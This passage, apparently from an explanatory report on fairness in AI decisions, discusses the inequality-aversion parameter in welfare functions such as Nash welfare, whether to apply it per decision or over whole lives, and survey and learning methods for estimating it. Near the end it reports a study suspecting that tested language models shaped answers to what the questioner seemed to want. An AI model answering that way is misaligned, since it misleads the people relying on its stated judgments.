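Only Bakker and colleagues and Ding and colleagues measured the effect of changing alpha, and both found it small. Alpha could still matter in other settings, because it makes a difference only when the available options force a trade-off between people. Bakker and colleagues gave their model everyone's opinions and instructed it to write a consensus, so lopsided candidates like (9, 1) may have been rare. Ding and colleagues' personas were nearly equal from the start. A system that sets priorities for scarce housing would face much sharper conflicts.

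Developers can check for such conflicts before they choose a value of alpha. For each response, they would take the utility of the worst-off person, then the total for the two worst-off people, and so on up to the whole group. If one response's total is at least as high as every other response's at each stage, no alpha ranks another response above it. For example, utilities of (3, 4, 8) pass this test against (2, 5, 7), because the totals are 3, 7 and 15 compared with 2, 7 and 14. Neither (9, 1) nor (4, 4) passes against the other, since the first has the larger sum and the second the larger minimum. The share of prompts on which no response passes would show how often alpha could matter, provided that people's utilities are comparable.

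## Whether the function applies to each decision or to whole lives

Suppose an AI system makes two decisions for the same two people. The first offers utilities of (9, 1) or (4, 4), and the second offers (1, 9) or (4, 4). If the system applies Nash welfare to each decision separately, it picks (4, 4) both times, because 4 × 4 is more than 9 × 1, and each person ends up with 8. It could instead add up each person's utilities from both decisions and apply Nash welfare to the totals.

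| First choice | Second choice | Totals | Product of totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (10, 10) | 100 |
| (9, 1) | (4, 4) | (13, 5) | 65 |
| (4, 4) | (1, 9) | (5, 13) | 65 |
| (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (8, 8) | 64 |

The system then picks the unequal option both times, and each person gets 10. Alpha is 1 in both calculations, but judging the decisions one at a time leaves both people worse off and leads to the lowest product in the table. The same conflict arises at any alpha above 0.5, because the system picks (4, 4) in each separate decision even though (10, 10) has both the largest sum and the largest minimum.

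Judging the two decisions separately gives the wrong answer because it treats one person at two decisions as two people. The system in effect compares (9, 1, 1, 9) with (4, 4, 4, 4) and protects whoever gets 1, even though that person gets 9 from the other decision.

Hall and colleagues reach a similar result with the task in their example, which places a burden of 10 on one agent or 8 on each of two. If the task comes up twice, a rule that minimises the larger burden each time splits it both times, so each agent bears 16. Taking turns would leave each with 10. In the paper's simulated week of bus services, applying maximin day by day also gave both the city and the suburb less over the week than the versions with a longer planning horizon.

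### What the utilities cover

The meaning of a value of alpha therefore depends on what the utilities cover, which could be a single output, one domain such as medical questions, a month, or a lifetime. Suppose the choice is again between (9, 1) and (4, 4), and the system adds each option's utilities to what the two people already have.

| What the utilities cover | Already received | Product with (9, 1) | Product with (4, 4) | Nash choice |
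|---|---|---|---|---|
| This decision | (0, 0) | 9 | 16 | (4, 4) |
| This domain | (2, 6) | 77 | 60 | (9, 1) |
| This month | (30, 12) | 507 | 544 | (4, 4) |
| Whole life | (1,000, 900) | 909,109 | 907,616 | (9, 1) |

Applied to the month alone, Nash welfare favours (4, 4) because the second person is far behind. Over their whole lives the two people are almost equally well off, and a few units barely change either total, so Nash welfare behaves much like the plain sum. Existing wellbeing enters the arithmetic in the same way as the constant C_0 that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward. Unlike C_0, which is arbitrary, existing wellbeing is a fact about each person, though it may not be possible to measure.

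The Kolm-Pollak function's inequality aversion doesn't fade as totals grow, because adding the same amount to everyone's total doesn't change its ranking. But a κ chosen for single decisions can be extreme over longer periods. At κ = 0.2, a person 8 units behind another has about 5 times the other's weight, and a person 100 units behind has about 485 million times.

### What a system has to remember

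When the function applies to each person's total, the best action depends on what each person has already received. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two actions, where the first gives 1 unit to the first person and the second gives 1 unit to the second person. If the totals so far are (10, 2), the second action is better, and if they are (2, 10), the first is. The paper uses a Gini rule, but Nash welfare gives the same answer, since (10, 3) has a product of 30 and (11, 2) has a product of 22. A policy based only on the present situation can't choose correctly in both cases.

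Forgetting who has already benefited can greatly reduce welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with n people in which one person, chosen at random, first gets a reward of 1. The system then has to choose one person to leave out while everyone else gets 1. If it remembers who got the first reward, it leaves that person out, everyone ends with 1, and Nash welfare (here the geometric mean) is 1. If it doesn't remember, it has a 1/n chance of guessing right, and a wrong guess leaves somebody with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, or 0.1 with ten people.

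Standard reinforcement learning does not keep such a record. It gives the system a reward at each step based on the current state and action, and adds up the rewards. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if a single reward of this kind can represent an objective over several people's expected totals, so can a weighted sum of their rewards. Such a reward therefore cannot represent Nash welfare or the other curved functions without some change to the setup.

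The usual change is to make each person's running total part of the state. Siddique and colleagues then reward each step with the change in welfare, W(totals after) − W(totals before). These changes add up to the welfare of the final totals, so ordinary methods can maximise it. In the two-decision example, with W as the product, choosing (9, 1) gives a reward of 9, and then choosing (1, 9) gives 100 − 9 = 91. Choosing (4, 4) twice gives 16 and then 48. Although (9, 1) gives a smaller first reward than (4, 4), a system that plans ahead learns to choose it because the two rewards add up to 100 rather than 64.

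The policy needs a record of what each person has already received only if the developers care about the totals people actually end up with. Hall and colleagues note that if the function applies to expected totals instead (ex ante evaluation), a policy that considers only the current state and the time is enough. Pardeshi and colleagues defend expected utilities partly by arguing that they match long-run averages when one policy runs many times. For example, if a coin toss chooses between (9, 1) and (1, 9) each time, each person's average approaches 5 without any record. The averages converge slowly, though. After 100 tosses, each person's expected total is 500, but the gap between their actual totals has a standard deviation of 80.

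### The cost of remembering

Tracking each person's running total greatly increases the number of states. If each total can take 101 values, every original state becomes 10,201 states with two people and about 10^20 with ten. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, point out that totals are usually continuous, so a system can't list every state and has to generalise from samples.

Fan and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare, even when nothing is random. Their proof treats each step as giving one indivisible item to one of n people, and dividing such items to maximise Nash welfare is already known to be hard. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected totals is much easier, because a policy can in effect split an item by randomising.

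In practice, researchers use approximations. The algorithm of Fan and colleagues estimates each person's future reward separately, adds the reward that person has already received, and picks the action with the highest Nash welfare. In a simulated taxi service, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the alternatives they tested, including a version that used the same estimates but ignored past rewards. Learning slowed as they added more groups of passengers.

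Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, found a way to learn from less data. After each real experience, their system also calculates what would have happened if its record had been different, which is easy because the record changes by a known rule. In a simulation where a server shared doughnuts among five customers, this method achieved higher Nash welfare than the other learning methods they compared.

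Siddique and colleagues leave the main policy unchanged and train a small separate network that takes the running totals as input and shifts the policy's choices towards whoever is behind. In a task of protecting two interacting species, the adjusted policies kept the scarcer one at a higher level than the originals did. In a harvesting task with four crops, the adjustment raised the worst crop's reward from 0.01 to just 0.03 with one standard algorithm. Training that algorithm directly on the Gini rule raised that reward to 52 but cut the total from 700 to 483, and direct training did not help the worst crop with the other two algorithms. None of these experiments involved real people.

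Planning over a longer period can also fail if the compensation never arrives. Hall and colleagues simulated households sharing a power grid, with a controller that plans several hours ahead but carries out only the first step before planning again. Under maximin, one plan gave a household no grid energy at first and made up for it later. Each new plan can postpone that compensation, so the household may never receive it. When the researchers reduced the capacity of some lines, the maximin plans spread the burden across all households, but the steps actually carried out burdened the worst-affected household even more than the utilitarian rule did. The controller has to count what people have already lost as well as what it plans to give them.

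Annotators usually compare chatbot responses to the same prompt, so the rewards learned from these comparisons include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A person's total over 1,000 prompts includes 1,000 of these constants and therefore means very little. Developers could measure each response against a standard answer to the same prompt, but they would still need to know how good the standard answers are for each person. A plain sum of everyone's rewards avoids this problem because the constants don't affect which response has the highest sum.

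### Equality and time

Even with perfect records, it isn't obvious that the function should apply to whole lives. In *Equality and Time* (1989), the philosopher Dennis McKerlie imagined a society in which a privileged group and an oppressed group change places, so that everyone's life as a whole is equally good. He thought an egalitarian could still object, because at any given time some people live far better than others. His case has the same structure as the two-decision example, with decades in place of decisions.

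Matthew Adler applies prioritarianism to lifetime wellbeing, mainly because a good year compensates a person for an earlier hard one, whereas someone who loses so that another person can gain gets nothing in return. A rule that gives priority to bad periods can also make a person's whole life worse, as happens to both people in the two-decision example.

The whole-life view can favor a minor need over an urgent one. Suppose one patient has had a wonderful life, worth 90 so far, and is now in agony. Another has had a poor life, worth 30, and has a headache. The only painkiller would add 5 to the first life or 2 to the second. Maximizing lifetime Nash welfare means giving it to the patient with the headache, because 90 × 32 = 2,880 is more than 95 × 30 = 2,850. Most doctors would treat the patient in agony, regardless of how well each patient's life had gone.

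A second view compares people at the same stage of life, such as one person's childhood with another's. On this view, it can be objectionable that one child goes hungry and another doesn't, even if the hungry child will be rich later. But suppose that in some society everyone is comfortable when young and neglected when old, so old people live in crowded homes across the street from prosperous young families. Neither comparing the same stages nor comparing whole lives reveals any inequality, because everyone has the same comfortable youth and the same bad old age.

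The third view compares people at the same moment, so it does capture the difference across the street. It also favours the patient in agony. But it doesn't account for how one person's moments fit together. Suppose a patient would have ten days at a utility of 5, and a painful treatment would reduce the first day to 0.5 and raise the other nine to 6. The treatment would raise the total from 50 to 54.5 but lower the product of the daily utilities from about 9.8 million to about 5 million. A system that applied Nash welfare to each day would therefore refuse a treatment that the patient has good reason to want.

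Heitzig and Potham build this third view into their objective for AI systems. Their "momentism" axiom makes long-term value depend only on people's total power at each moment, after adjusting for inequality. A separate parameter penalises unevenness over time. Suppose that at each of two moments one person has four options and another has one. The objective gives the same score whether the same person is powerless both times or they take turns. Taking turns seems clearly fairer, but only a rule that tracks each person over time can score it higher for that reason.

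Larry Temkin argued in *Inequality* that comparing complete lives isn't enough, and McKerlie later defended giving some priority both to people who are badly off at a particular time and to people whose lives are bad overall. This mixed view fits the cases best, but it needs two values of alpha and a weight between them, and the philosophical arguments don't determine any of the three. For AI systems, the choice probably depends on whether later benefits can make up for present losses. They can when an assistant plans a household's meals, but an assistant that sorts emergency calls should base its decisions on who needs help now.

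### What one assistant can see

No assistant has the information that whole-life evaluation requires. A chatbot has a person's questions and perhaps some feedback on its answers, but little information about their health, income or friendships. Its own records can be a misleading substitute. Someone with a good doctor and a lawyer may rarely use the chatbot, so they seem to have received less help than someone who relies on it for everything. A system that tried to even out these totals would give priority to the first person, who is probably better off. Collecting the missing information would mean keeping an intimate file on every user, and many people would reasonably refuse.

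Many systems also affect the same people. If two companies' systems each make one of the decisions in the two-decision example, and each applies Nash welfare to its own decision, both choose (4, 4). Each person then gets 2 units less than the systems could have achieved together. The systems can also overcorrect. If someone is 10 units behind and two systems each make up the full difference, that person ends up 10 units ahead.

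Separability lets a system ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect, but the system must still consider the rest of the lives of those it does affect. With the plain sum, each system can maximise its own part and the total will still be as high as possible, provided that one system's choice doesn't change what another can offer.

### Baselines, budgets and the plain sum

One compromise is to estimate how well off each person is overall and add this baseline to their utility from each decision. When the stakes are small compared with the baselines, the isoelastic rule is almost a weighted sum of the utilities from the decision, with each person's weight equal to their baseline raised to the power −α. At α = 1, the system picks (4, 4) over (9, 1) only if the first person is more than about 1.67 times as well off as the second. At α = 2, the threshold falls to about 1.29.

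Baselines also solve much of the coordination problem. If both people start at 100, two separate systems given these baselines will choose (9, 1) and (1, 9) without communicating, and both people gain 10. But errors in the baselines can change the choice. With true baselines of 100 and 50, Nash welfare is higher for (4, 4) than for (9, 1), but overestimating the second person's baseline by 30 percent reverses that ranking. Developers would probably have to rely on averages for groups, such as income bands or regions, which would miss badly off people in prosperous groups.

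Another compromise is to keep a record for a limited period. Alamdari and colleagues consider 80,000 vaccine doses for two countries. One plan sends the first country 20,000 a month for two months, then does the same for the second. Another sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries get 40,000 doses under either plan, so an assessment at the end can't distinguish the plans, but a monthly assessment shows that the second country had to wait under the first plan. COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines, took countries' past allocations into account because it wanted them to progress at the same rate.

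Klassen and Alamdari (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest a similar approach, in which a system reflects different people's conflicting values at different times. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) discusses a proportional standard, under which a group making up a given percentage of the people affected should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. This standard needs no utilities, but it counts trivial and important decisions equally unless someone weights them.

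The length of the period can change what the system chooses. If the record resets every month, and (9, 1) is on offer on the last day of one month and (1, 9) on the first day of the next, the system goes back to choosing (4, 4) twice. If someone comes off slightly worse every month, their losses also don't carry over from one month to the next. A rolling window, which Hall and colleagues mention, avoids the sudden reset but still drops older outcomes. A reasonable period would be no longer than people can wait for compensation without lasting harm, which might be a few weeks for household chores and no time for pain relief.

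For small everyday stakes, the plain sum may be the best choice. Hall and colleagues consider it suitable when differences in cost are comparable but people's overall levels depend on things outside the system. The sum requires no record of the past, and gains and losses tend to even out if they fall on different people each time.

Gains and losses from small decisions don't always even out. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose system maximises completed deliveries and so neglects the same hard-to-reach places day after day. If (9, 1) beats (4, 4) under the plain sum in 1,000 decisions and the same person always gets the 1, the totals are 9,000 and 1,000 instead of 4,000 each. No single decision had high stakes, but the total gap is large enough to matter over a lifetime. A developer who uses the plain sum for small decisions would therefore need to check from time to time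 whether the same people keep losing, and give them more weight if they do.

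## How the parameter's value is measured and learned

Suppose someone prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1). The isoelastic rule ranks these options equally at alpha = 0.5, so the choice implies that the person's alpha is above 0.5. Choosing (9, 1) would have implied an alpha below 0.5. If the same person also prefers (9, 1) to (3, 3), their alpha must be below 1, where those two options tie. A third choice, between (9, 1) and (3.5, 3.5), would show whether alpha is above or below about 0.74.

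Choices between two uneven options are less informative, because their ranking can switch more than once as alpha rises. Someone who prefers (2, 2, 9) to (1.9, 5, 5) could have an alpha below about 0.46 or above about 14.5.

Researchers can't show people utilities directly, so they have to ask about something familiar, such as life satisfaction, income or years of life. Their estimates of the parameter vary greatly with how they ask.

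### Rating each step up

In August 2025, Layard and Oparina surveyed 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents rated their own lives, saw how ratings are spread across the population, and then judged how important it is to raise someone by one point from each level. The researchers set the importance of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave every later step a number from 0 to 100.

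| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

The isoelastic function gives someone at 3 a weight 3^α times that of someone at 9. The medians, 83 and 49, have a ratio of about 1.69, which implies an α of 0.48. A regression on all the steps that respondents rated freely gives the same figure. If utility is life satisfaction, the typical respondent would therefore be almost indifferent between (9, 1) and (4, 4).

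The standard error is 0.013, but choices in the analysis change the estimate by more than that. Estimating the mean instead of the median raises alpha to 0.62, while including the fixed first step lowers it to 0.39. The main analysis drops 353 answers of zero because zero has no logarithm, and keeping them lowers alpha to 0.42.

The design may also have encouraged respondents to favour the worse-off. The step from 2 to 3 had the highest possible score, so nobody could rate a later step as more important. Even a utilitarian would rate the step from 2 to 3 higher than a step from 9 to 10 if it improved someone's life more. Layard and Oparina reply that people's answers are about equally consistent at every point on the scale when researchers ask them again, which is indirect evidence that the points are evenly spaced.

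The estimate also depends on the zero point. If a life at level 2 were neither good nor bad for the person living it, levels 3 and 9 would become utilities of 1 and 7, and the same median answers would imply an alpha of about 0.27.

Many respondents struggled with the task. Alpha was −0.10 for the 21 percent who said the questions made no sense at all, compared with 0.61 for those who said the questions made complete sense. People who found the task hard tended to give every step the same score, which looks like utilitarianism but may just be confusion, so the figure of 0.48 may be too low. But leaving these people out would give more weight to respondents with more education, who found the questions clearer.

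Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.57 among people whose own life satisfaction was 7 or lower, but only 0.32 among those at 8 and 0.14 among those at 10. Happier people may care less about low life satisfaction because they don't experience it themselves. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since alpha was higher among people with household incomes above £60,000 (0.54) than among those below £20,000 (0.44). Alpha was also higher for people under 35 (0.55) than for those aged 55 or over (0.36), and higher for men (0.49) than for women (0.38).

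Even a moderate alpha would change some official decisions. In Britain, life satisfaction is the implicit goal of the Treasury's Green Book, which explains how officials should appraise policies. But appraisals of wellbeing usually count a one-point gain equally whoever receives it, which amounts to alpha = 0. Suppose one policy raises the life satisfaction of 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and another, at the same cost, raises that of 1,500 people from 8 to 9. With alpha = 0, the second policy comes out ahead because it helps more people. With the survey's weights, each gain from 2 to 3 counts as 100 and each gain from 8 to 9 as 50, so the first policy scores 100,000 and the second 75,000.

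Some governments let officials give extra weight to income gains for poorer households. The usual reason is that extra money adds more utility when a person has less of it, so these weights don't reveal an official view about inequality in utility.

### Gambling with a population

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used gambles instead. They described five lives to 300 British adults, ranging from a thriving life, which participants typically rated 10, to an isolated life of poverty and illness, typically rated 2. Participants then imagined choosing a policy for a population that included themselves. For example, one policy would give everybody a life rated 4, while the other would give some people a life rated 6 and the rest a life rated 2. The risk of the worse life started at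 1 in 2 and fell in stages, to as little as 1 in a million, until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

If someone is indifferent when the risk is p, then p times the loss equals (1 − p) times the gain, so the loss counts for (1 − p)/p times as much as the gain. Someone who refuses at a risk of 1 in 5 but accepts at 1 in 10 weighs the loss between 4 and 9 times as much as the gain.

Excluding gambles that involved death, the median ratio was 4.0 for society and 2.2 for participants' own medical risks. For society, 87 percent of participants gave losses more weight than gains. Aversion to inequality was almost uncorrelated with position on a left-right political scale (−0.05), and supporters of different parties gave similar answers. Cooper and colleagues suggest that questions about life satisfaction don't trigger people's usual positions on economic policy. A sample of 300 could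 miss a weak link with politics, but probably not a strong one.

These ratios imply much more aversion to inequality than the British survey did, though they aren't values of alpha. If a two-point loss counts four times as much as a two-point gain at every level, each two-point step up the scale is worth a quarter of the one below it. A rise from 8 to 10 is then worth less than 2 percent of a rise from 2 to 4, compared with more than 50 percent in the survey by Layard and Oparina. Other ways of combining the gamblers' answers give about 7 or 13 percent instead of less than 2. To match the range from less than 2 to 13 percent, the isoelastic function would need an alpha between about 1.8 and 3.5.

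The isoelastic function may not fit these answers best. Under the Kolm-Pollak function, the loss-to-gain ratio is the same at every level, and a ratio of 4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7. The median ratio was indeed the same, 6.1, in all three gambles that didn't involve death. But the risks offered were so widely spaced that anyone with a ratio between 4 and 9 would have had the same recorded score.

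Part of the difference between the two studies comes from how people handle risk. The gamblers knew that the policy would affect them, so their answers reflect some caution about their own outcomes. People also tend to overweight small probabilities. Extrapolating from earlier research, Cooper and colleagues estimate that a typical person treats a chance of 1 in a million as if it were 1 in 500.

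They tested how much this matters by calculating the equally distributed equivalent of life satisfaction in Britain, where the average is 7.45. The equivalent was 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average, depending on whose choices they used and how they combined them. After they corrected for overweighted probabilities, it was 0.30 to 0.74 points below.

### Transfers and whole societies

Research on income shows a similar gap between methods. In the "leaky bucket" method, which goes back to the economist Arthur Okun, respondents say how much waste they would accept in moving money from richer people to poorer ones. The resulting values of alpha are usually between 0.1 and 0.5, according to Layard and Oparina. When people instead choose between a society with a higher average income and one with less inequality, the values range from 1 to over 3. Both sets of estimates apply to money, so they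 also reflect its diminishing marginal utility.

The gap has large practical consequences. Suppose one household has four times the income of another. At alpha = 0.25, a transfer from the richer household to the poorer one is worthwhile only if less than about 29 percent of the money is lost in the process. At alpha = 2, it is worthwhile even if 93 percent is lost.

A transfer has an obvious loser, whereas a choice between two societies doesn't seem to take anything from anyone. People can dislike inequality and still object to redistribution, so Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, deliberately showed no starting point. A choice between societies also makes it harder to see how much average income is given up for equality. Respondents compare ranges or tables of incomes, and they may look mainly at the poorest group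 without working out the change in the average.

Hurley and colleagues used this method to compare income with health. They randomly assigned 1,964 Ontario residents to choose between distributions of income, of healthy life expectancy, or of both together. One option was close to the real Canadian distribution. The other had a higher average, but with enough extra inequality for the two options to tie at a chosen alpha between 1 and 3. Each answer showed only whether that person's alpha was above or below that value, as in the choice between (9, 1) and (4, 4).

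For income, the average alpha was 3.27. At that value, Canadians would give up about 56 percent of average income to have the rest divided equally. For health, the average was 1.17, but almost nobody was near it, since about half the respondents seemed to have an alpha below 1 and nearly half above 3. When the researchers fitted a model with two types of people, they estimated an alpha of 0.3 for one type and 7.3 for the other.

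The same pattern would appear if half the respondents always chose the more equal option and the other half always chose the higher average, without weighing the amounts. The health options differed by only 1 percent in average life expectancy, so the amounts may have seemed too small to matter. Respondents' written reasons partly fit this explanation. Those who chose the more equal option mostly mentioned fairness or the worst-off group, and the others mostly mentioned a higher average or the chance to do well.

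In this study, everyone saw all three types of question, but the order affected the answers, so the researchers used only each person's answers to the first type. The income and health results therefore came from different people. In *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) asked the same people about both income and health, in two English surveys of about 2,000 people each. Respondents chose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's place in it. For example, incomes might range from £20,000 to £100,000 in one society and from £30,000 to £70,000 in the other. In the 2016 survey, respondents also rated how far they agreed that reducing inequality was more important than improving the total.

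Aversion was about 0.8 for health and between 0.8 and 1.5 for income, although in the 2017 survey the difference between the two could have been due to chance. The lottery questions gave higher values than the direct ones. Costa-Font and Cowell point out that the lotteries are less explicit about what is given up for equality. Answers to the lottery questions also clustered at the extremes, much as the Canadian answers on health did.

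The study's figures measure the percentage rise in income that would make up for a 1 percent rise in inequality, where inequality is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They are not values of alpha. In the example with the two income ranges, a person who is indifferent between them scores 0.36 on this measure but has an alpha of about 2.7 if incomes are spread evenly over each range. Using the study's figures as alpha in the isoelastic formula would therefore greatly understate people's aversion to inequality.

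| Study | What people judged | Method | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layard and Oparina | Life satisfaction | Rating each one-point step | Median of 0.48 |
| Cooper and colleagues | Life satisfaction | Gambles for a population | About 1.8 to 3.5, converted from one comparison |
| Earlier income studies | Income | Transfers that waste some money | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Earlier income studies | Income | Choosing between societies | 1 to over 3 |
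| Hurley and colleagues | Income | Choosing between societies | Mean of 3.27 |
| Hurley and colleagues | Health | Choosing between societies | Mean of 1.17, with two opposed camps |

Earlier estimates for health vary even more, from less than 1.5 to over 25. Many of those studies measured attitudes to health gaps between rich and poor, which people seem to mind more than other health differences.

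Nobody has shown which method is right. Direct questions make the trade-off visible but encourage respondents to spread their answers neatly along a scale. Indirect questions are closer to real decisions but easier to misread. Developers using one of these estimates should probably choose the study whose question most resembles the decision their system will make.

### Choosing one option for a group

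In other experiments, participants are told the utilities and say what somebody should do. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once* (Gates, Griffiths and Dragan, 2020), a hotel manager has to pick one drink for two guests. In one example, the four drinks give the guests utilities of 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, and 2 and 12. The third drink has the highest total and the second has the highest minimum. About 35 people took part in each version of the experiment, and each made 20 choices.

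The researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to the total, the lower utility, the higher utility and equality. When they pooled the participants' data, all of the weight fell on the lower utility, which matches maximin. The result was the same whether the manager was a human or a robot, and whether the guests were friends or strangers. In a version where participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which, the weight was split almost evenly between the lower utility and the total. When participants chose several drinks for the same guests, they protected whoever was worse off over the whole series.

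These results don't show that people's alpha is extremely high. The isoelastic rule prefers (5, 8) to (4, 11) whenever alpha is above about 1.5, and the researchers didn't test any of the family's rules between the plain sum and maximin.

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested one such rule, Nash welfare. American participants picked the "best compromise" among three health proposals that affected three equally large groups. One proposal might save one group $1 per medical visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the larger sum (203 versus 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

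When Nash welfare and the sum differed and participants saw only numbers, 54 percent of answers matched Nash welfare and 17 percent matched the sum. With bar charts, the figures were 76 and 12 percent, even though the area of the bars represented the sum. Participants also preferred Nash welfare to maximin when the two differed.

The charts seem to have helped people understand the question. When the sum and the product favoured the same proposal, 42 percent of answers matched it without charts and 73 percent matched it with bar charts. Random guessing would have matched it 33 percent of the time.

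In the example, though, choosing $51 for everyone only implies an alpha above about 0.47, close to the median in the British life-satisfaction survey. The word "compromise" may also have steered people towards even outcomes. This experiment and the one with drinks are compatible if most people's alpha lies between 0 and the maximin limit, but neither was designed to estimate alpha.

Moore and colleagues also found that the sum and the product favoured different proposals in 17 percent of randomly generated cases. In three existing datasets of moral and social judgments, the figure ranged from 0.7 to 15 percent.

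### Learning alpha from decisions

A machine could also estimate alpha from past decisions. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, American health officials decided when to close schools. Closures helped medically vulnerable people but harmed many students and parents. If officials were trying to maximise a welfare function, and if we know how each decision affected each person, their choices are evidence about alpha.

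Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) calculated how many examples it would take to learn the parameter, first when the decision-maker gives each option a welfare score, and then when they only choose between pairs of options. The table shows how the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of people affected, d.

| Data | Everyone's weight is known | Weights must also be learned |
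|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | Does not grow with d | d log d |
| Choices between pairs | log d | d log d |

When the weights are known, a few choices are enough to learn alpha because the ranking of two options that affect d people switches fewer than 2d times as alpha changes. So n choices divide the possible values of alpha into at most roughly 2dn ranges, and all the values within a range predict the same answers. With a million people and 30 choices, there are at most about 60 million ranges but more than a billion possible sets of answers. Most sets of answers would contradict every value of alpha, so a value that fits all 30 answers is unlikely to do so by luck.

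Mistakes in the data increase the number of choices needed, by a factor of about 1.6 if a random 10 percent of recorded choices are wrong and by a factor of 25 if 40 percent are wrong. Learning everyone's weights takes many more choices. A system for a whole country would need more than any official could provide, unless developers assumed equal weights or assigned weights to a small number of groups.

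The researchers tested their method with data from an American charity that distributes donated food. Earlier work had estimated how 18 people involved with the charity, such as donors and volunteers, valued each possible recipient. The researchers then simulated welfare judgments using a known exponent and known weights. With welfare scores, the method came close to the true exponent. With pairwise choices and an alpha of 2.62, its estimates varied more, probably because changing a high alpha makes little difference to the predicted choices. The test shows that the method can recover alpha when judgments follow a single value, but real officials' judgments may not.

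Errors in the utilities would also distort the result. For example, if the analyst's figures are the squares of people's true utilities, a utilitarian official will appear to have an alpha of 0.5. Past decisions also reflect lobbying, legal limits and habit, and the method would attribute the effects of all of these to the official's views about inequality.

Similar methods can estimate the exponent implicit in a language model's choices. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) tested models with pairs of options that harmed several groups to different degrees. After each answer, the algorithm discarded the exponents that the answer ruled out and picked a new pair to divide the rest. It needed about 10 questions on average and never more than 25. The exponents apply to harms, so a value of 1 corresponds to the plain total, higher values mean more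 aversion to inequality, and the values don't convert directly into alpha.

The search was fast, but its result depended on the starting point. In a disaster-relief scenario, all four models (GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4) appeared roughly utilitarian when the search began at an exponent of 1, and tended to appear more egalitarian when it began at the other extreme. A chooser with a fixed exponent would have given the same result both times. Becquey and colleagues suspect that the models were guessing what the questioner wanted to hear, and suggest mixing in random questions to prevent this. Llama 4 was also more egalitarian than Llama 3 or Gemma 3. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer would need to run the search from several starting points to find out.

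People may have the same problem. The Canadian respondents' answers depended on question order, and about 10 percent of the English respondents who answered follow-up lottery questions contradicted themselves. If people work out their view while answering, the first question can influence their answers to all the later ones.

### When people disagree about alpha

Even with perfect measurements, people would have different values of alpha, and someone would have to combine them. Layard and Oparina use the median partly because they think the median voter's view should be decisive. This makes sense when there are two options and one gives everyone the same outcome. Everyone with an alpha above the tipping point prefers the equal option and everyone below it prefers the other, so the majority agrees with the median voter.

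It can fail when both options are uneven. Suppose three voters with alphas of 0, 1 and 20 choose between (2, 2, 9) and (1.9, 5, 5). The first and third voters both prefer (2, 2, 9), so they outvote the median voter, who prefers (1.9, 5, 5).

Averaging judges' views is also difficult, because methods that all sound fair can give results that differ by a factor of about 20. Suppose one judge has an alpha of 0 and another has an alpha of 2, and they are weighing a person with a welfare level of 1 against a person with a level of 9. The first judge gives both people equal weight, and the second gives the worse-off person 81 times as much weight as the other. Averaging the alphas gives the worse-off person 9 times the weight, while averaging the two ratios gives them 41 times. But if we set the worse-off person's weight at 1 and average the two judges' weights for the better-off person, the worse-off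 person gets only about twice the weight of the other.

Cooper and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each participant's curve to have the same standard deviation across the current British population, so that everyone has equal influence. The average curve for society then gives an equally distributed equivalent of 6.53, and the median curve gives 5.69. Unlike the median, the average takes account of how strongly people feel about each difference.

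Neither approach works well when people fall into two camps, as the Canadians seemed to on health. An alpha of 2 would be a compromise that very few of them would have chosen. A developer could still defend it as fair to both sides, but couldn't claim that it represents public opinion.

It is also unclear whose opinions should count. The recent studies cover Britain, Ontario and the United States, while a widely used chatbot affects people almost everywhere. People with a lot at stake may answer in their own interest, and in the British survey the happiest people were the least averse to inequality. Those with the worst lives are too few to change the median answer, since only about 1 percent of people in Britain rate their life satisfaction below 2.

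Asking people to imagine that they don't know their own position reduces this bias, but it changes the question. In the experiment with drinks, it moved choices towards a larger total. In the study with gambles, 73 percent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives. So people seem to treat fairness between others differently from prudence for themselves, while Harsanyi's impartial observer treats them as the same. Using the veil of ignorance to measure alpha therefore assumes an answer to part of the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians.

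Layard and Oparina say that choosing a welfare function is an ethical question with no scientific answer, but that public opinion matters for political decisions. Relying on public opinion is reasonable for a government, which needs public consent and can change its policy after an election, but it is less convincing as an argument about ethics. A utilitarian has no reason to change position just because most people value a step from 2 to 3 more than a step from 9 to 10, especially if many of them may not be thinking of the steps as equal in utility.

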